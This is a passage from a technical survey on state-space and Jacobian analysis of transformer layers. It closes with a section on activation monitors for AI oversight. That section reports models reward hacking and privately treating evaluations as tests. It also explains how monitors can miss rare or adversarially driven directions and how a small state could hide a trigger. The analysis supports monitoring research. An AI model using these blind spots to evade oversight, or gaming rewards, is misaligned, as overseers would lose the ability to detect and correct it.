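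Replacing the non-normal part with random numbers of the same total size raised the effective rank to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo, so the narrowing depends on how training arranged these entries and not just on their size. Non-normality explains only part of the narrowing, because Llama's effective rank without it is still only 45, about 1% of the model's width. That figure depends partly on the order chosen for the eigenvalues in the Schur decomposition, since any order is allowed and different orders leave different normal matrices.

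Non-normality varies with depth. Fernando and Guitchounts compare the 64 leading input directions of each layer's average Jacobian with its 64 leading output directions. The overlap is 1 for a normal matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. In Llama, the overlap rises from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. The late layers look closer to normal because the copied residual stream makes up more of their Jacobians. When the copy is subtracted, the overlap stays below about 0.20 at every layer.

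They also report that about 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, which describe rotation. This is weaker evidence of structure than it sounds, because a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of independent random numbers would have about 98.8% of its eigenvalues in such pairs.

### Average Jacobians and missing context

The non-normality experiment uses Jacobians averaged over the 1,000 passages. Fernando and Guitchounts do not specify whether the main analysis also uses averages or multiplies the Jacobians of each passage separately. The results of the two analyses nearly match in Llama and Gemma, which suggests that both use averages, but they differ by about 30% in OLMo.

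The choice matters because averaging Jacobians across prompts can raise or lower the rank. Suppose a layer keeps two directions intact for one prompt, and for another prompt keeps the first and reverses the second. Each Jacobian has rank two, but the second direction cancels in the average, which has rank one. If the layer instead transmits a single, different direction for each prompt, each Jacobian has rank one and the average has rank two. Skifstad and colleagues found only moderate similarity between prompts in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, so we can't assume that an average Jacobian represents individual prompts there.

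Each Jacobian also comes from an isolated copy of a layer that receives only the last token. Attention therefore always gives that token a weight of 1, and the Jacobian does not capture any shift of attention between the token and its context. The isolated layer would also produce a different output from the one recorded in the real pass. The product of these Jacobians is therefore not the derivative of any actual forward pass, even though each factor is an exact derivative of the isolated layer. Repeating the calculation with the frozen context that Nettasinghe and Joseph use would avoid this problem.

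### Weak channels still transmit

The effective rank does not support Fernando and Guitchounts's conclusion that the bottleneck "bounds from above how many independent features any single forward pass can propagate". For each of Llama's layers, they measured a typical condition number (the largest singular value divided by the smallest) between roughly 100 and a million. Because these numbers are finite, each layer can be inverted, and so can a product of such layers, which means that all 4,096 directions get through in exact arithmetic.

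Many of those directions are surely too weak to matter, but the effective rank doesn't measure how many. A matrix with one channel of gain 1 and a thousand channels of gain 0.01 has 1,001 working channels, but its entropy-based effective rank is 2.5. If normal text varies a hundred times as much along one of the weak channels as along the strong one, the two channels have the same effect on the final vector. A later readout can also be more sensitive to a weak channel than to a strong one. Hankel singular values account for both differences, whereas this effective rank weights all input and output directions equally.

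The figure of 6.7 also applies only to changes that enter before the first layer. Attention brings in information from other tokens at every layer, and changes that enter later pass through fewer Jacobians. A feature of an earlier sentence might reach the last token at layer 15 without passing through the early layers of that token's own stream.

### Alignment between neighbouring layers

Fernando and Guitchounts found that the match between each layer's strongest output directions and the next layer's strongest input directions is close to chance almost everywhere. Even in OLMo's middle layers, with the copied stream subtracted, it reaches only 0.09 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. A close match would let changes pass efficiently from layer to layer.

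Aubry, Meng and colleagues seem to report the opposite in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024). They studied more than 30 language models and found that the leading singular vectors of different layers align during training. Models with stronger alignment also scored better on benchmarks (R² = 0.80).

The two results are compatible because they concern different pairs of directions. Aubry and colleagues check whether two layers have the same input directions and the same output directions. Fernando and Guitchounts check whether one layer's output directions match the next layer's input directions. Suppose two consecutive layers both read from direction v and write to a perpendicular direction u. They are perfectly aligned by Aubry and colleagues' standard, but the second layer does not read what the first has written.

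The Jacobians also differ, because Aubry and colleagues calculate them for individual prompts with the full context and leave out the copied stream. Their score can be well above 0 even for unrelated layers. They measure the mismatch as the square root of a sum of squares, usually divide it by the sum of the leading singular values, and subtract the result from 1. Two unrelated layers with ten equal singular values would therefore score about 1 − 1/√10, or 0.68. The contrast between trained and untrained models is better evidence than the score alone.

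Farid found that training reduces the alignment between the directions that consecutive layers stretch in Pythia, one of the model families in which Aubry and colleagues saw alignment grow. The results may again differ because the studies compare different directions. Shared singular vectors are encouraging for building a reduced model because they suggest that one small set of directions could serve several layers. If one layer's output directions align only weakly with the next layer's input directions, the reduced model also has to include the directions that connect them.

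### What the published numbers count

Several small numbers in this literature look like estimates of the same thing but describe different objects.

| Number | Object | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10.8 | Attention writes at one layer of Qwen3-8B-Base | Total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction |
| 5.9 to about 42 | Product of all layer Jacobians in three models | Entropy-based effective rank |
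| 32 | Reduced model of GPT-2 | State variables that the researchers chose to keep |
| 10 to 50 | Topic fingerprints in Qwen2.5-3B | Modes after which matching subjects improves little |

Dhor and Chen's 10.8 describes the inputs, not their effect on later layers. It also uses the formula that gives the smallest result, so an entropy-based count of the same inputs would be higher. The 32 in Nettasinghe and Joseph's surrogate is a design choice for one injection direction per layer and one final score. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* uses 50 modes, a number chosen from tests on a single model and dependent on how many directions help to tell exam subjects apart. None of these numbers counts the Hankel singular values above a stated tolerance.

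Intrinsic dimension, another common measure, is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the set of activations. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one even though it spans two dimensions. Estimators are often based on how quickly a point's number of neighbours grows with distance. On a d-dimensional surface, doubling the radius multiplies that number by about 2ᵈ.

Intrinsic dimension can differ greatly from the order of a linear model. Activations could lie on a curve that spans all 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream. Their intrinsic dimension would be one, but a linear model might need many state variables to reproduce them. Activations could also fill a 50-dimensional region in which only three directions affect the chosen output, giving an intrinsic dimension of 50 and an effective state dimension of three.

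### State along the token sequence

The same ideas apply if we treat token positions as time. The state is then the information the model must retain about the text so far, instead of what one layer passes to the next.

*Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* (Parnichkun et al., 2025) applies the rank test for time-varying systems to sequence models. With its weights held fixed, attention is a triangular matrix. At each cut between tokens, the rank of the block that maps earlier tokens to later outputs is the size of the smallest state that could replace those earlier tokens.

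In a four-token sequence cut after the second token, the attention weights from tokens 3 and 4 to tokens 1 and 2 form a two-by-two block. If every token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, the block has rows (1/3, 1/3) and (1/4, 1/4). Its rank is one because the later tokens depend only on the sum of the first two. If token 3 attends only to token 1 and token 4 only to token 2, the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the rank is two. The model stores both earlier tokens in either case, so the amount of stored data doesn't show how much memory is needed. The rank also changes with the text because the attention weights depend on the text.

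In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) build a matrix of a model's logits, with prompts as rows and possible continuations as columns, and find that it is close to low rank. It resembles a Hankel matrix because the rows describe pasts and the columns describe futures. The method uses only the model's outputs, so the rank describes the model's behaviour as a whole and can't show how many directions pass between two particular layers.

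### Experiments where the true state is known

A hidden Markov model generates text by moving at random between hidden states and emitting a token at each move. Someone who sees only the tokens can predict the next one optimally by tracking the belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. With m hidden states, the probability of any past followed by any future is a row of m numbers times a column of m numbers. A table of these probabilities therefore has rank at most m, by the same argument that limits the rank of a Hankel matrix. The belief state has m − 1 free numbers because its probabilities add up to 1.

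In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) used such processes to test six open language models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models and trained linear probes to recover the belief state from the residual stream. Previous work had found belief states in small transformers trained on such sequences, but the six language models had to infer the process from the prompt.

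At the best layer, the probes achieved an R² of 0.83 to 0.99 on held-out positions. Each probe was trained on only 1,000 positions, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of the main model's residual stream, so it could have fitted the training data perfectly even if the activations had no real relationship to the belief states. The held-out results rule this out, as does the very poor performance of control probes trained on shuffled belief states.

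The probe directions also affect predictions. When Balcells and colleagues set the activations along these directions to match the correct belief state, the predictions stayed about as good as in the unaltered model. Setting the activations to match an unrelated belief state made the predictions much worse.

This shows that a model can use a state with a few dimensions inside a stream of thousands, but it does not rule out other relevant information in the stream. Probes trained on one process recovered the belief states of related processes better than the relationship between the processes would predict, so the activations contain additional information. In most cases, a separately trained readout from an intermediate layer also predicted the next letter better than the model's own output did, so some of the useful information in the state never fully reaches the output.

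These processes would be a good test of order-selection rules because the correct dimension is known in advance. For a process with three hidden states, the belief state has two free numbers. Once the model has inferred the process, an experimenter could apply each rule to its responses and see which rules find two dimensions and which also count the extra information.

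## Where nonlinearity breaks the linear tools

Suppose the early layers of a network store two numbers, a and b, in a token's residual stream. Later layers can still add to either number, and a unit near the end outputs the product ab. The state between these layers must hold both numbers, because adding 1 to a changes the output by b, while adding 1 to b changes it by a. The correct model order is therefore two, but a linear method can give zero, one or two.

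| Method | Linear response to a and b | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian at a = b = 0 | None | 0 |
| Jacobian at any other point | b times the change in a, plus a times the change in b | 1 |
| Least-squares fit, a and b independent with mean zero | None | 0 |
| Least-squares fit, a and b independent with means 3 and 1 | a + 3b, plus a constant | 1 |
| Gradient times its own transpose, averaged over data | Two separate directions | 2 |

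More data would not improve the fit in the third row. For any given a, the values of b average to zero, so the best slope for a is zero, and the same holds for b.

Products like this are common in transformers. Each hidden unit in the gated MLPs of Llama and Qwen models computes two linear projections of the stream, passes one through an activation function and multiplies the result by the other, and each layer has thousands of these units. Attention also multiplies two quantities that depend on the stream, its weights and its values.

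### The best linear approximation

In control engineering, the best linear approximation of a nonlinear system is the linear model with the smallest expected squared error for a given class of inputs (Schoukens, Vaes and Pintelon, 2016, *Linear System Identification in a Nonlinear Setting*). The remaining error is uncorrelated with the inputs, even though the inputs determine it completely, so it is easy to mistake for noise.

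With Gaussian inputs, only odd nonlinearities affect the linear approximation. An odd function, such as a cube, changes sign when all its inputs do. The product ab is even, so it contributes only to the error.

The best linear approximation also depends on the inputs. For a unit that computes u³, the best slope is the average of u⁴ divided by the average of u². If the inputs have variance 1, the slope is 3 for Gaussian inputs, 1.8 for uniform ones and 1.5 for a sine wave, while the derivative at zero is 0. Doubling the size of the inputs quadruples each fitted slope.

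Schoukens and colleagues fitted a linear model to an electronic circuit that imitates a spring which stiffens as it stretches. The model worked reasonably well for inputs of the size used in the fit, but its errors became very large beyond that range. The calculated uncertainty was also too low, as the actual spread across ten repeated fits was about 1.6 times the predicted one. Dhor and Chen compare two halves of a text collection, which avoids relying on a formula for uncertainty but still measures only how stable the fit is for that kind of text.

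The survey *Identification of block-oriented nonlinear systems starting from linear approximations* (2016) finds that a linear fit can give the correct order of the dynamics in systems made of linear dynamic blocks and separate nonlinear functions. For example, if a linear system feeds one fixed nonlinear function and the inputs are Gaussian, the linear approximation equals the linear system times a constant. The order is then correct unless the constant is zero, as it is when the function squares its input. A transformer has new nonlinear functions at every layer, so this result doesn't guarantee that a linear fit will give the right order there.

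### Attention weights and normalization

*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) separates attention's response to a small change into two parts: the effect of changing the attention weights while the values they multiply stay fixed, and the effect of changing the values while the weights stay fixed. Larger changes also produce a third part, the change in the weights times the change in the values, which no linear model contains.

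This third part matters most when the other tokens can also change. With a frozen context, changing the last token does not affect the values of earlier tokens. Changing an earlier token can alter both its attention weight and its value. If the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the value from 1 to 3, the contribution rises by 1.3. The linear estimate is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7, little more than half the actual rise, because it omits the product of the two changes, 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

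Attention weights are most sensitive to changes in their scores when attention is split between tokens. The derivative of a weight w with respect to its own score is w(1 − w), which is 0.25 at w = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at w = 0.99. A head that attends almost entirely to one token therefore looks insensitive until another token's score gets close to that token's score. Jaca and colleagues found that the heads of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, rarely reach this extreme. The entropy of their attention was between 0.4 and 0.8 of its maximum.

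Jaca and colleagues also estimated the largest factor by which each attention layer can amplify a change to the whole token sequence. This factor exceeded 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the sequence length. They connect this growth to the interaction between attention weights and values, but fixed attention weights could produce it too. If all N tokens attend only to the first, a change to that token's value appears N times, and its total size grows by a factor of √N.

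Normalization causes errors of a more predictable size. Its Jacobian removes the part of a change that points along the vector and divides the rest by the vector's root mean square. For an injection perpendicular to the residual vector, the linear prediction for the normalized vector misses by about 5% of the injection's effect when the injection is 10% as long as the vector, 10% when it is 20% as long, and 41% when the two are equally long. A single normalization step therefore adds modest error at ordinary steering strengths, but a forward pass contains dozens of these steps.

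Very large outlier coordinates complicate normalization. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Sun and colleagues found that a few activations can be up to 100,000 times as large as the others, and that their values hardly depend on the input. In a milder case, a vector has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 1,000 and the others with a typical size of 1. As long as the outlier stays constant, it keeps the divisor nearly constant, so normalization is almost linear in the other coordinates. But if an intervention lowers the outlier by 10%, all the other normalized coordinates grow by 11%.

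The same coordinate can make a poor model look excellent. It accounts for 99.6% of the vector's squared length, so a map that copies it and predicts zero for every other coordinate would appear to explain 99.6% of the variance if the mean is not subtracted.

### Expert routing and the ends of the network

Mixture-of-experts models replace each large MLP with many smaller ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring few run. Consider a router that picks two of three experts, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.99. A softmax over the chosen pair gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the third score rises slightly to 1.01, the third expert replaces the second and gets a weight of about 0.27.

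The layer Jacobian treats the choice of experts as fixed, so computing it on either side of this switch does not show that the switch is near. GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B-Base have no experts, so their results may not generalize to models that do. How much routing matters in practice depends on how often tokens lie near a switch and how different the competing experts' outputs are.

Linear fits also tend to do worse at the ends of a network, though nonlinearity may not be the whole reason. Jaca and colleagues added small random changes to a token and followed them through the layers. The changes grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last layers, so the gain differs greatly between the ends and the middle. In the middle, their size was proportional to the size of the initial change raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, so the response to changes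 this small was practically linear.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) report a sharp early drop in the mutual information between a coordinate's values at successive layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Mutual information also captures nonlinear relationships, so a nonlinear function of the same coordinate could not make up for the loss. The coordinate's next value must depend more on other coordinates or other tokens, and a linear model that includes them might predict it well.

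### Thresholds in the residual stream

Changing a vector in an early layer can have almost no effect on the final vector until the change passes a threshold. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues took the last token's vector after the first layer and moved it in 50 steps from its value for one prompt to its value for another. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the final vector hardly changed near either end but jumped in between. For prompts with similar meanings, it changed at a nearly even rate.

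Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages, the jump was steeper in larger models and after more training. Untrained networks responded almost linearly. Janiak and colleagues saw similar behaviour in several model families but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, 2026) did find these plateaus in Gemma-2-9B when they rotated activations toward chosen directions instead of moving between two prompts.

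A plateau is compatible with the nearly linear response that Jaca and colleagues measured, since a response can be proportional to the input and still have a very low slope. But extrapolating that slope to larger perturbations can mislead. With a Jacobian taken on the plateau, the direction has a tiny Hankel singular value and balanced truncation drops it, even though a larger perturbation along the same direction can change the model's answer. The effective state dimension therefore depends on the size of the perturbations as well as the output tolerance.

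Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested how two directions combine. They rotated an early activation without changing its length, measured the change in the second-to-last layer's vector, and found the angle at which this change crossed a threshold. Then they repeated the test for mixtures of the two directions. If s₁ and s₂ are the pushes along each direction, divided by the push that crosses the threshold alone, their results approximately follow

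s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ = 1.

A linear network gives p = 2 if the effects of the two directions are perpendicular. The average p was 2.42 for concept directions, 2.28 for sparse autoencoder features, and 2.21 for directions chosen to have a large downstream effect. Three kinds of control direction gave 2.03 to 2.05. The result for concept directions also held in five other models.

These exponents suggest that the network responds more strongly to certain directions than to mixtures of them. This selectivity would be useful if the model stores more features than it has dimensions, because each active feature then interferes slightly with the others. But the departure from p = 2 is small. To have the same effect as a push along one direction, an equal mixture of two directions needs a total push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large, which is 3 to 6% larger for these averages. In a small artificial network with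 known features, p was 3 to 3.4, which makes the push 12 to 15% larger. Since the directions used for language models are only approximately right, the true p for those models may also be higher than these averages.

A linear network could produce the same gap for an individual pair of directions. If the downstream effects of the two directions point slightly against each other, with a cosine of about −0.1, their mixture also needs a 5 to 6% larger push. Reversing one direction would distinguish the explanations, because the gap would then change sign in a linear network but remain in a network that responds more strongly to single directions than to mixtures. A p near 2 doesn't establish linearity either, because random directions have p near 2 and the response along each of them can still plateau.

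### Recovery and compensation

Later layers can also reduce the effect of an injected vector. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) compares the residual vectors of altered and normal runs, and finds that their difference along the injected direction decays exponentially with depth while their cosine similarity returns toward 1. The paper interprets this as active recovery.

Neither measurement requires a nonlinear explanation. A linear map with an eigenvalue of 0.8 along the injected direction would also produce exponential decay. The cosine would rise even if the difference stayed the same size, because the residual vectors grow with depth. The difference could also shrink along the injected direction while growing along others. A stronger test would inject several sizes of the same vector. Linear recovery would remove the same fraction at every size, whereas a threshold would let through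 a larger fraction of a large injection.

Removing a component is a larger change than most injections, and other layers may compensate for it. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed an attention layer, another layer could take over part of its function, which they called the Hydra effect. A chain of layer Jacobians includes the later layers' first-order response, so it can predict some of the compensation for a small reduction in a component's output. But removing the component completely may activate mechanisms that are barely active in the normal run.

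Normalization alone makes the effects of removing a component and doubling it unequal. Suppose a residual vector has a component of length 6 and a perpendicular remainder of length 8. The component makes up 0.6 of the normalized vector's length. Removing it lowers this fraction by 0.6, but doubling it raises the fraction by only 0.23. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* that Lindsey found removing a sparse autoencoder feature affected a model's performance much more than doubling it. If performance were linear in the feature, the two changes would be equal and opposite. Normalization would produce little asymmetry for features that make up a small part of the vector, so other nonlinearities probably contribute.

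*Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* illustrates how hard removal experiments are to interpret. In the 24-layer Pythia-410M, the experiment switches off either all attention writes or all MLP writes from a chosen layer onward. The table tracks the token that the unaltered model ranks first for one prompt. The last column gives the change in the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty.

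| First layer affected (counting from 0) | Rank without attention | Rank without MLPs | Entropy change without MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 29 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 8 | 112 | 1.44 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 | 5.03 |
| 16 | 2 | 1 | 4.53 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 2.16 |
| 23 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |

Without the MLPs from layer 16 onward, the original token still ranks first, but the predictions overall change greatly. Removing only the MLPs from layer 20 onward drops the token to second place. This could reflect compensation, but it could also happen if some MLPs raise the token's score and others lower it. According to the paper, switching off a component may move activations outside their normal range, so a stable output doesn't prove the component is unnecessary.

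### Repairs and their costs

A switching model uses a different linear map in each region of the state space, along with a rule for choosing the region. It can represent abrupt expert routing and the two sides of a threshold, and each region can have its own model order. Its main drawback is the number of regions it can need, since a layer that picks 8 of 128 experts has about 1.4 trillion possible combinations. Because the experts' outputs add, it is more efficient to fit one map per expert and combine the maps using the router's weights.

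Ordinary MLPs would also need many linear pieces if every change in a gate's sign started a new region. Janiak and colleagues counted hundreds or thousands of sign changes in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B when moving between two prompts, although the output usually crossed only one visible boundary. A model with one piece per stable region would be much smaller, but someone would have to find the boundaries, and the response inside each region would be only approximately linear.

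Another option is to keep the linear model and add a few nonlinear terms. In the spring circuit, Schoukens and Ljung reduced the simulation error from 12% to 0.49% by adding 30 nonlinear coefficients. A version with one nonlinear function and three nonlinear coefficients reduced it to 0.40%. However, the circuit has only one nonlinear element, while each transformer layer has thousands.

Scherpen's nonlinear balancing, introduced in 1993, replaces the two Gramians with two functions of the state. The first is the least input energy needed to reach a state x, and the second is the output energy the system produces from x with no further input. For a linear system, they reduce to ½xᵀP⁻¹x and ½xᵀQx. For a nonlinear system, the importance of a direction can vary with the state, as in the product unit, where the effect of changing a depends on b.

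The method has to determine these functions over a whole region of the state space, typically by solving partial differential equations. For 32 state variables, a grid with ten points per coordinate would have 10³² points. The standard theory also assumes that the linearization at the reference state detects every direction, which is false for the product unit at a = b = 0. And because the output energy is calculated without later inputs, it is the same for a state with a = 5 and b = 0 as for one with a = b = 0, even though a later addition to b would make their outputs differ.

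Otto, Padovan and Rowley proposed a method that requires less computation. Like the basis of Bushnaq and colleagues, it replaces P with the covariance of sampled states and Q with an average built from output gradients. For the product unit with independent, zero-mean inputs, this gives the correct order of two, as in the last row of the first table. Otto and colleagues applied the method to a simulated fluid jet with about 100,000 state variables, so the size of a residual stream is not an obstacle. Backward passes supply the gradients.

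Like other averages over prompts, this one can count too many directions. The method also relies on derivatives at the sampled states, so if nearly all the samples lie on plateaus, a direction that leads across a boundary may look unimportant. The reduced model has to keep a nonlinear rule for its chosen variables, or it will lose the product again.

A Koopman lift could restore linear dynamics over a wide region, but this is difficult when the system has several equilibria, which are states it leaves unchanged. If a finite-dimensional linear model converges, its final state depends continuously on its starting state. In a system with two stable equilibria, however, starting points arbitrarily close together on opposite sides of a boundary can end up at different equilibria. No continuous lift into a finite-dimensional linear model can reproduce this while keeping the equilibria distinct.

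Islam and Bhadani (2026), in *Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs*, add that a lift must give different states different coordinates, because otherwise the lifted model would produce the same later outputs for both. They also stress that full-rank Gramians along one trajectory establish only local reachability and observability. Their experiment uses a linear electrical circuit with one equilibrium, so it does not test the harder case of several equilibria. An ordinary forward pass ends before the state can settle, so the border between basins of attraction becomes a steep transition. A lift could approximate this transition, but only with functions that change very quickly near the border, which are hard to fit reliably. Looped transformers can have true equilibria, so the difficulty applies to them directly.

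### Checking a linear model

We can test a linear model before trusting it by varying the size of the injection. Let f(ε) be a logit or probe score after adding ε times a chosen vector. In a linear system, (f(ε) − f(−ε)) / (2ε) stays the same as ε grows, and f(ε) + f(−ε) − 2f(0) stays at zero. A change in the first quantity indicates an odd nonlinearity, and a change in the second indicates an even one. The paired runs used to estimate a gain already provide f(ε) and f(−ε), so checking for even effects takes only one extra run per prompt to measure f(0).

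The test injections should range in size up to the largest one the model is meant to describe. Rounding limits how small they can be. Jaca and colleagues found that, with 16-bit numbers, changes below about 0.0005 disappeared into a constant floor. Each direction needs its own test because sensitivities can differ by a factor of about 70, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found. Schoukens and colleagues suggest comparing the nonlinear distortion with the accuracy the application requires, which gives a practical upper limit on the injection size ε for each direction.

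Single injections can miss interactions completely. At a = b = 0, changing only a or only b in the product unit has no effect at any size. To test superposition, we add two vectors u and v separately and together, and calculate

f(u + v) − f(u) − f(v) + f(0).

The interaction between two injected directions, u and v, is the output with both injected, minus the output with u alone, minus the output with v alone, plus the normal output. It is zero in a linear system. In a unit that multiplies a and b, where u changes only a and v changes only b, it equals the product of the two changes. The output should be a score or a vector, not the distance from the normal output, because distances don't add even in a linear network. It also helps to test u − v and to inject the two directions at different layers. With 32 directions there are 496 pairs at each layer, but random mixtures of all 32 can show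 whether interactions are common before the pairs are tested individually.

The last check is to refit the model on another kind of text, such as computer code instead of encyclopedia articles, and see whether the two fits differ by much more than the sampling floor. The sampling floor is the difference between fits to two halves of one collection. The fitted order can also change, even at the same tolerance. For the product unit, moving the means of a and b from zero to 3 and 1, respectively, raises the fitted order from zero to one, although the network is unchanged.

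## What state dimension could tell a monitor or an overseer

An activation monitor reads a model's internal vectors as the model runs and raises an alarm when they match a worrying pattern. Its builders must choose which directions to read and at which layers, and they need some idea of what those choices miss. A state-space model over depth could help them check the monitor's coverage and choose its layer. It could also flag unusual activations or show whether further training has changed the network.

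### Activation monitors at the end of 2026

Many monitors read only what a model writes, including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team expects this evidence to become weaker because more of the computation now happens without appearing in the text. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

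The simplest activation monitors are probes. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) applies them to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, tested three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. It located a direction associated with cheating by comparing average activations on simple synthetic code examples. The probes caught cases that language models reading the chain of thought missed.

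OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. The probes check every sampled token and escalate suspicious activity. The next layers are a model that reviews the case, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response.

Anthropic has also developed a way to translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second, shortened copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. When all vectors are scaled to length 1, the rebuilt ones explain 60 to 80% of the variance of the originals. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested that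 the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without saying so. The general theme of a description is usually right, but it can contain false details, such as a king the source text never mentions. According to Lindsey, tools that translate activations into text now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

No company is known to run a monitor built on a fitted model of how activations change from layer to layer. Probes and text descriptions interpret activations without predicting one layer from another. The closest method is the Jacobian lens, described earlier, which averages Jacobians from an intermediate layer to the output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve it by grouping each layer's activations into clusters and fitting a Jacobian to each cluster. Learned weights then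 combine these Jacobians into a single linear map per layer, mostly by discarding clusters that give poor readouts. In their tests, the new version was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. It is a research tool for reading concepts and does not reduce the dimension of the state.

### Coverage

A probe can perform well on known examples and still miss a behaviour that nobody thought to include. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. A state-space model could bound what a monitor misses.

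Suppose the later outputs y depend on the state at one layer through y = Ox, and O has rank r. We can then factor O as MW, where W has r rows, so that

y = M(Wx).

Two states with the same r numbers Wx produce exactly the same outputs, so a monitor that reads those numbers has all the information about y that the full vector contains. If the smaller singular values of O are tiny instead of zero, the unread part of the state can change y by at most σ(r+1) times its length. For example, if σ(r+1) = 0.01 and the unread part has length 20, y can change by at most 0.2.

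This argument uses only the singular values of O. Balanced truncation also accounts for how much inputs move each direction, which is risky for a monitor. A direction that normally varies by 0.001 and has a gain of 5 changes a logit by only 0.005 on ordinary text, so a reduced model would probably drop it. A strange prompt that moved the same direction by 2 would change the logit by 10. Dhor and Chen state that their input-weighted error bound applies to the measured distribution of inputs, not a worst-case adversarial signal.

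In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) treat prompts as control inputs and study which meanings those prompts can lead a language model to express. Under their assumptions about well-trained models, every meaning is reachable, though possibly with low probability. This result concerns text, not directions in the residual stream, but it gives an overseer good reason not to assume that an adversary's prompts will resemble those used to fit a state-space model.

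The outputs also have to include everything the overseer cares about. When a model works as an agent, the vector for the current token affects later tokens through attention. A monitor that covers only the next token's logits could miss information that the model uses 500 tokens later. The effective ranks of about 6 to 42 reported earlier describe only the path from a token's embedding to its own final vector, so they leave out this route. Including every later token as an output could raise the order considerably.

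Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, ask whether someone who sees only the text can determine the model's internal state. They prove that an observer who sees every token can do this for a standard transformer, because the tokens determine the activations. If the model also has a system prompt, with instructions hidden from the user, the same visible text can correspond to different internal states. An auditor who has the weights and the complete transcript can therefore recompute every activation, but still has to work out what the activations mean. Customers of closed models can't recompute the activations and have to rely on the provider.

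Nobody seems to have tested coverage in a language model. One direct test would change an activation only along the unread directions, by amounts that occur in real runs, and check whether the outputs stay within the tolerance. It should include pairs of changes as well as single ones, because a linear model can miss an interaction such as the product ab. The text descriptions need a similar test, because they leave 20 to 40% of the variance unexplained and that percentage does not show whether the missing part affects behaviour.

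### What seven numbers can hold

It is tempting to conclude that a network with a low state dimension has little room for hidden content. Llama's effective rank of 6.7 does not establish that seven coordinates carry everything relevant, but suppose they did. If later layers could distinguish 256 levels of each coordinate, each would hold 8 bits. Seven coordinates would then hold 56 bits, which is enough for

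2⁵⁶ ≈ 7 × 10¹⁶

distinct values. Eight bits per coordinate is a reasonable figure for illustration, since numbers in bfloat16, a common format for activations, have eight significant bits.

Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so specifying one takes 17 bits. The 56 bits available at one layer for a single token position could therefore specify any sequence of three tokens. Interference between features would reduce the number of usable levels, but even four levels per coordinate would leave more than 16,000 combinations. Some dangerous content needs much less capacity, such as whether a secret trigger phrase has appeared in the prompt, which takes one bit.

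A seven-dimensional state can represent more than seven features. It has room for 126 directions that are all at least 60 degrees apart, and each can stand for a feature. If only one feature is active at a time, it scores 1 and every other scores at most 0.5, so a later layer can easily identify it. A monitor that reads all seven coordinates has the same information as that layer, but it still needs a rule for interpreting them. A linear probe might be too simple. With seven inputs, it can produce every possible yes-or-no labelling of eight suitably placed points, but not of any set of nine.

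Rare behaviours cause a different problem, because they may never make it into the seven coordinates. Suppose residual vectors have length 100 and a linear fit typically misses by 25, similar to the relative errors in Dhor and Chen's separate fits for each layer. On one prompt in 100,000, a behaviour moves the vector by 20 along a direction that nothing else uses. This adds an average of

20² / 100,000 = 0.004

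to the squared error, compared with 25² = 625 from everything else. A state variable that captured the behaviour perfectly would reduce the error by about 0.0006%. Any method that ranks directions by their average contribution would drop this one among the first.

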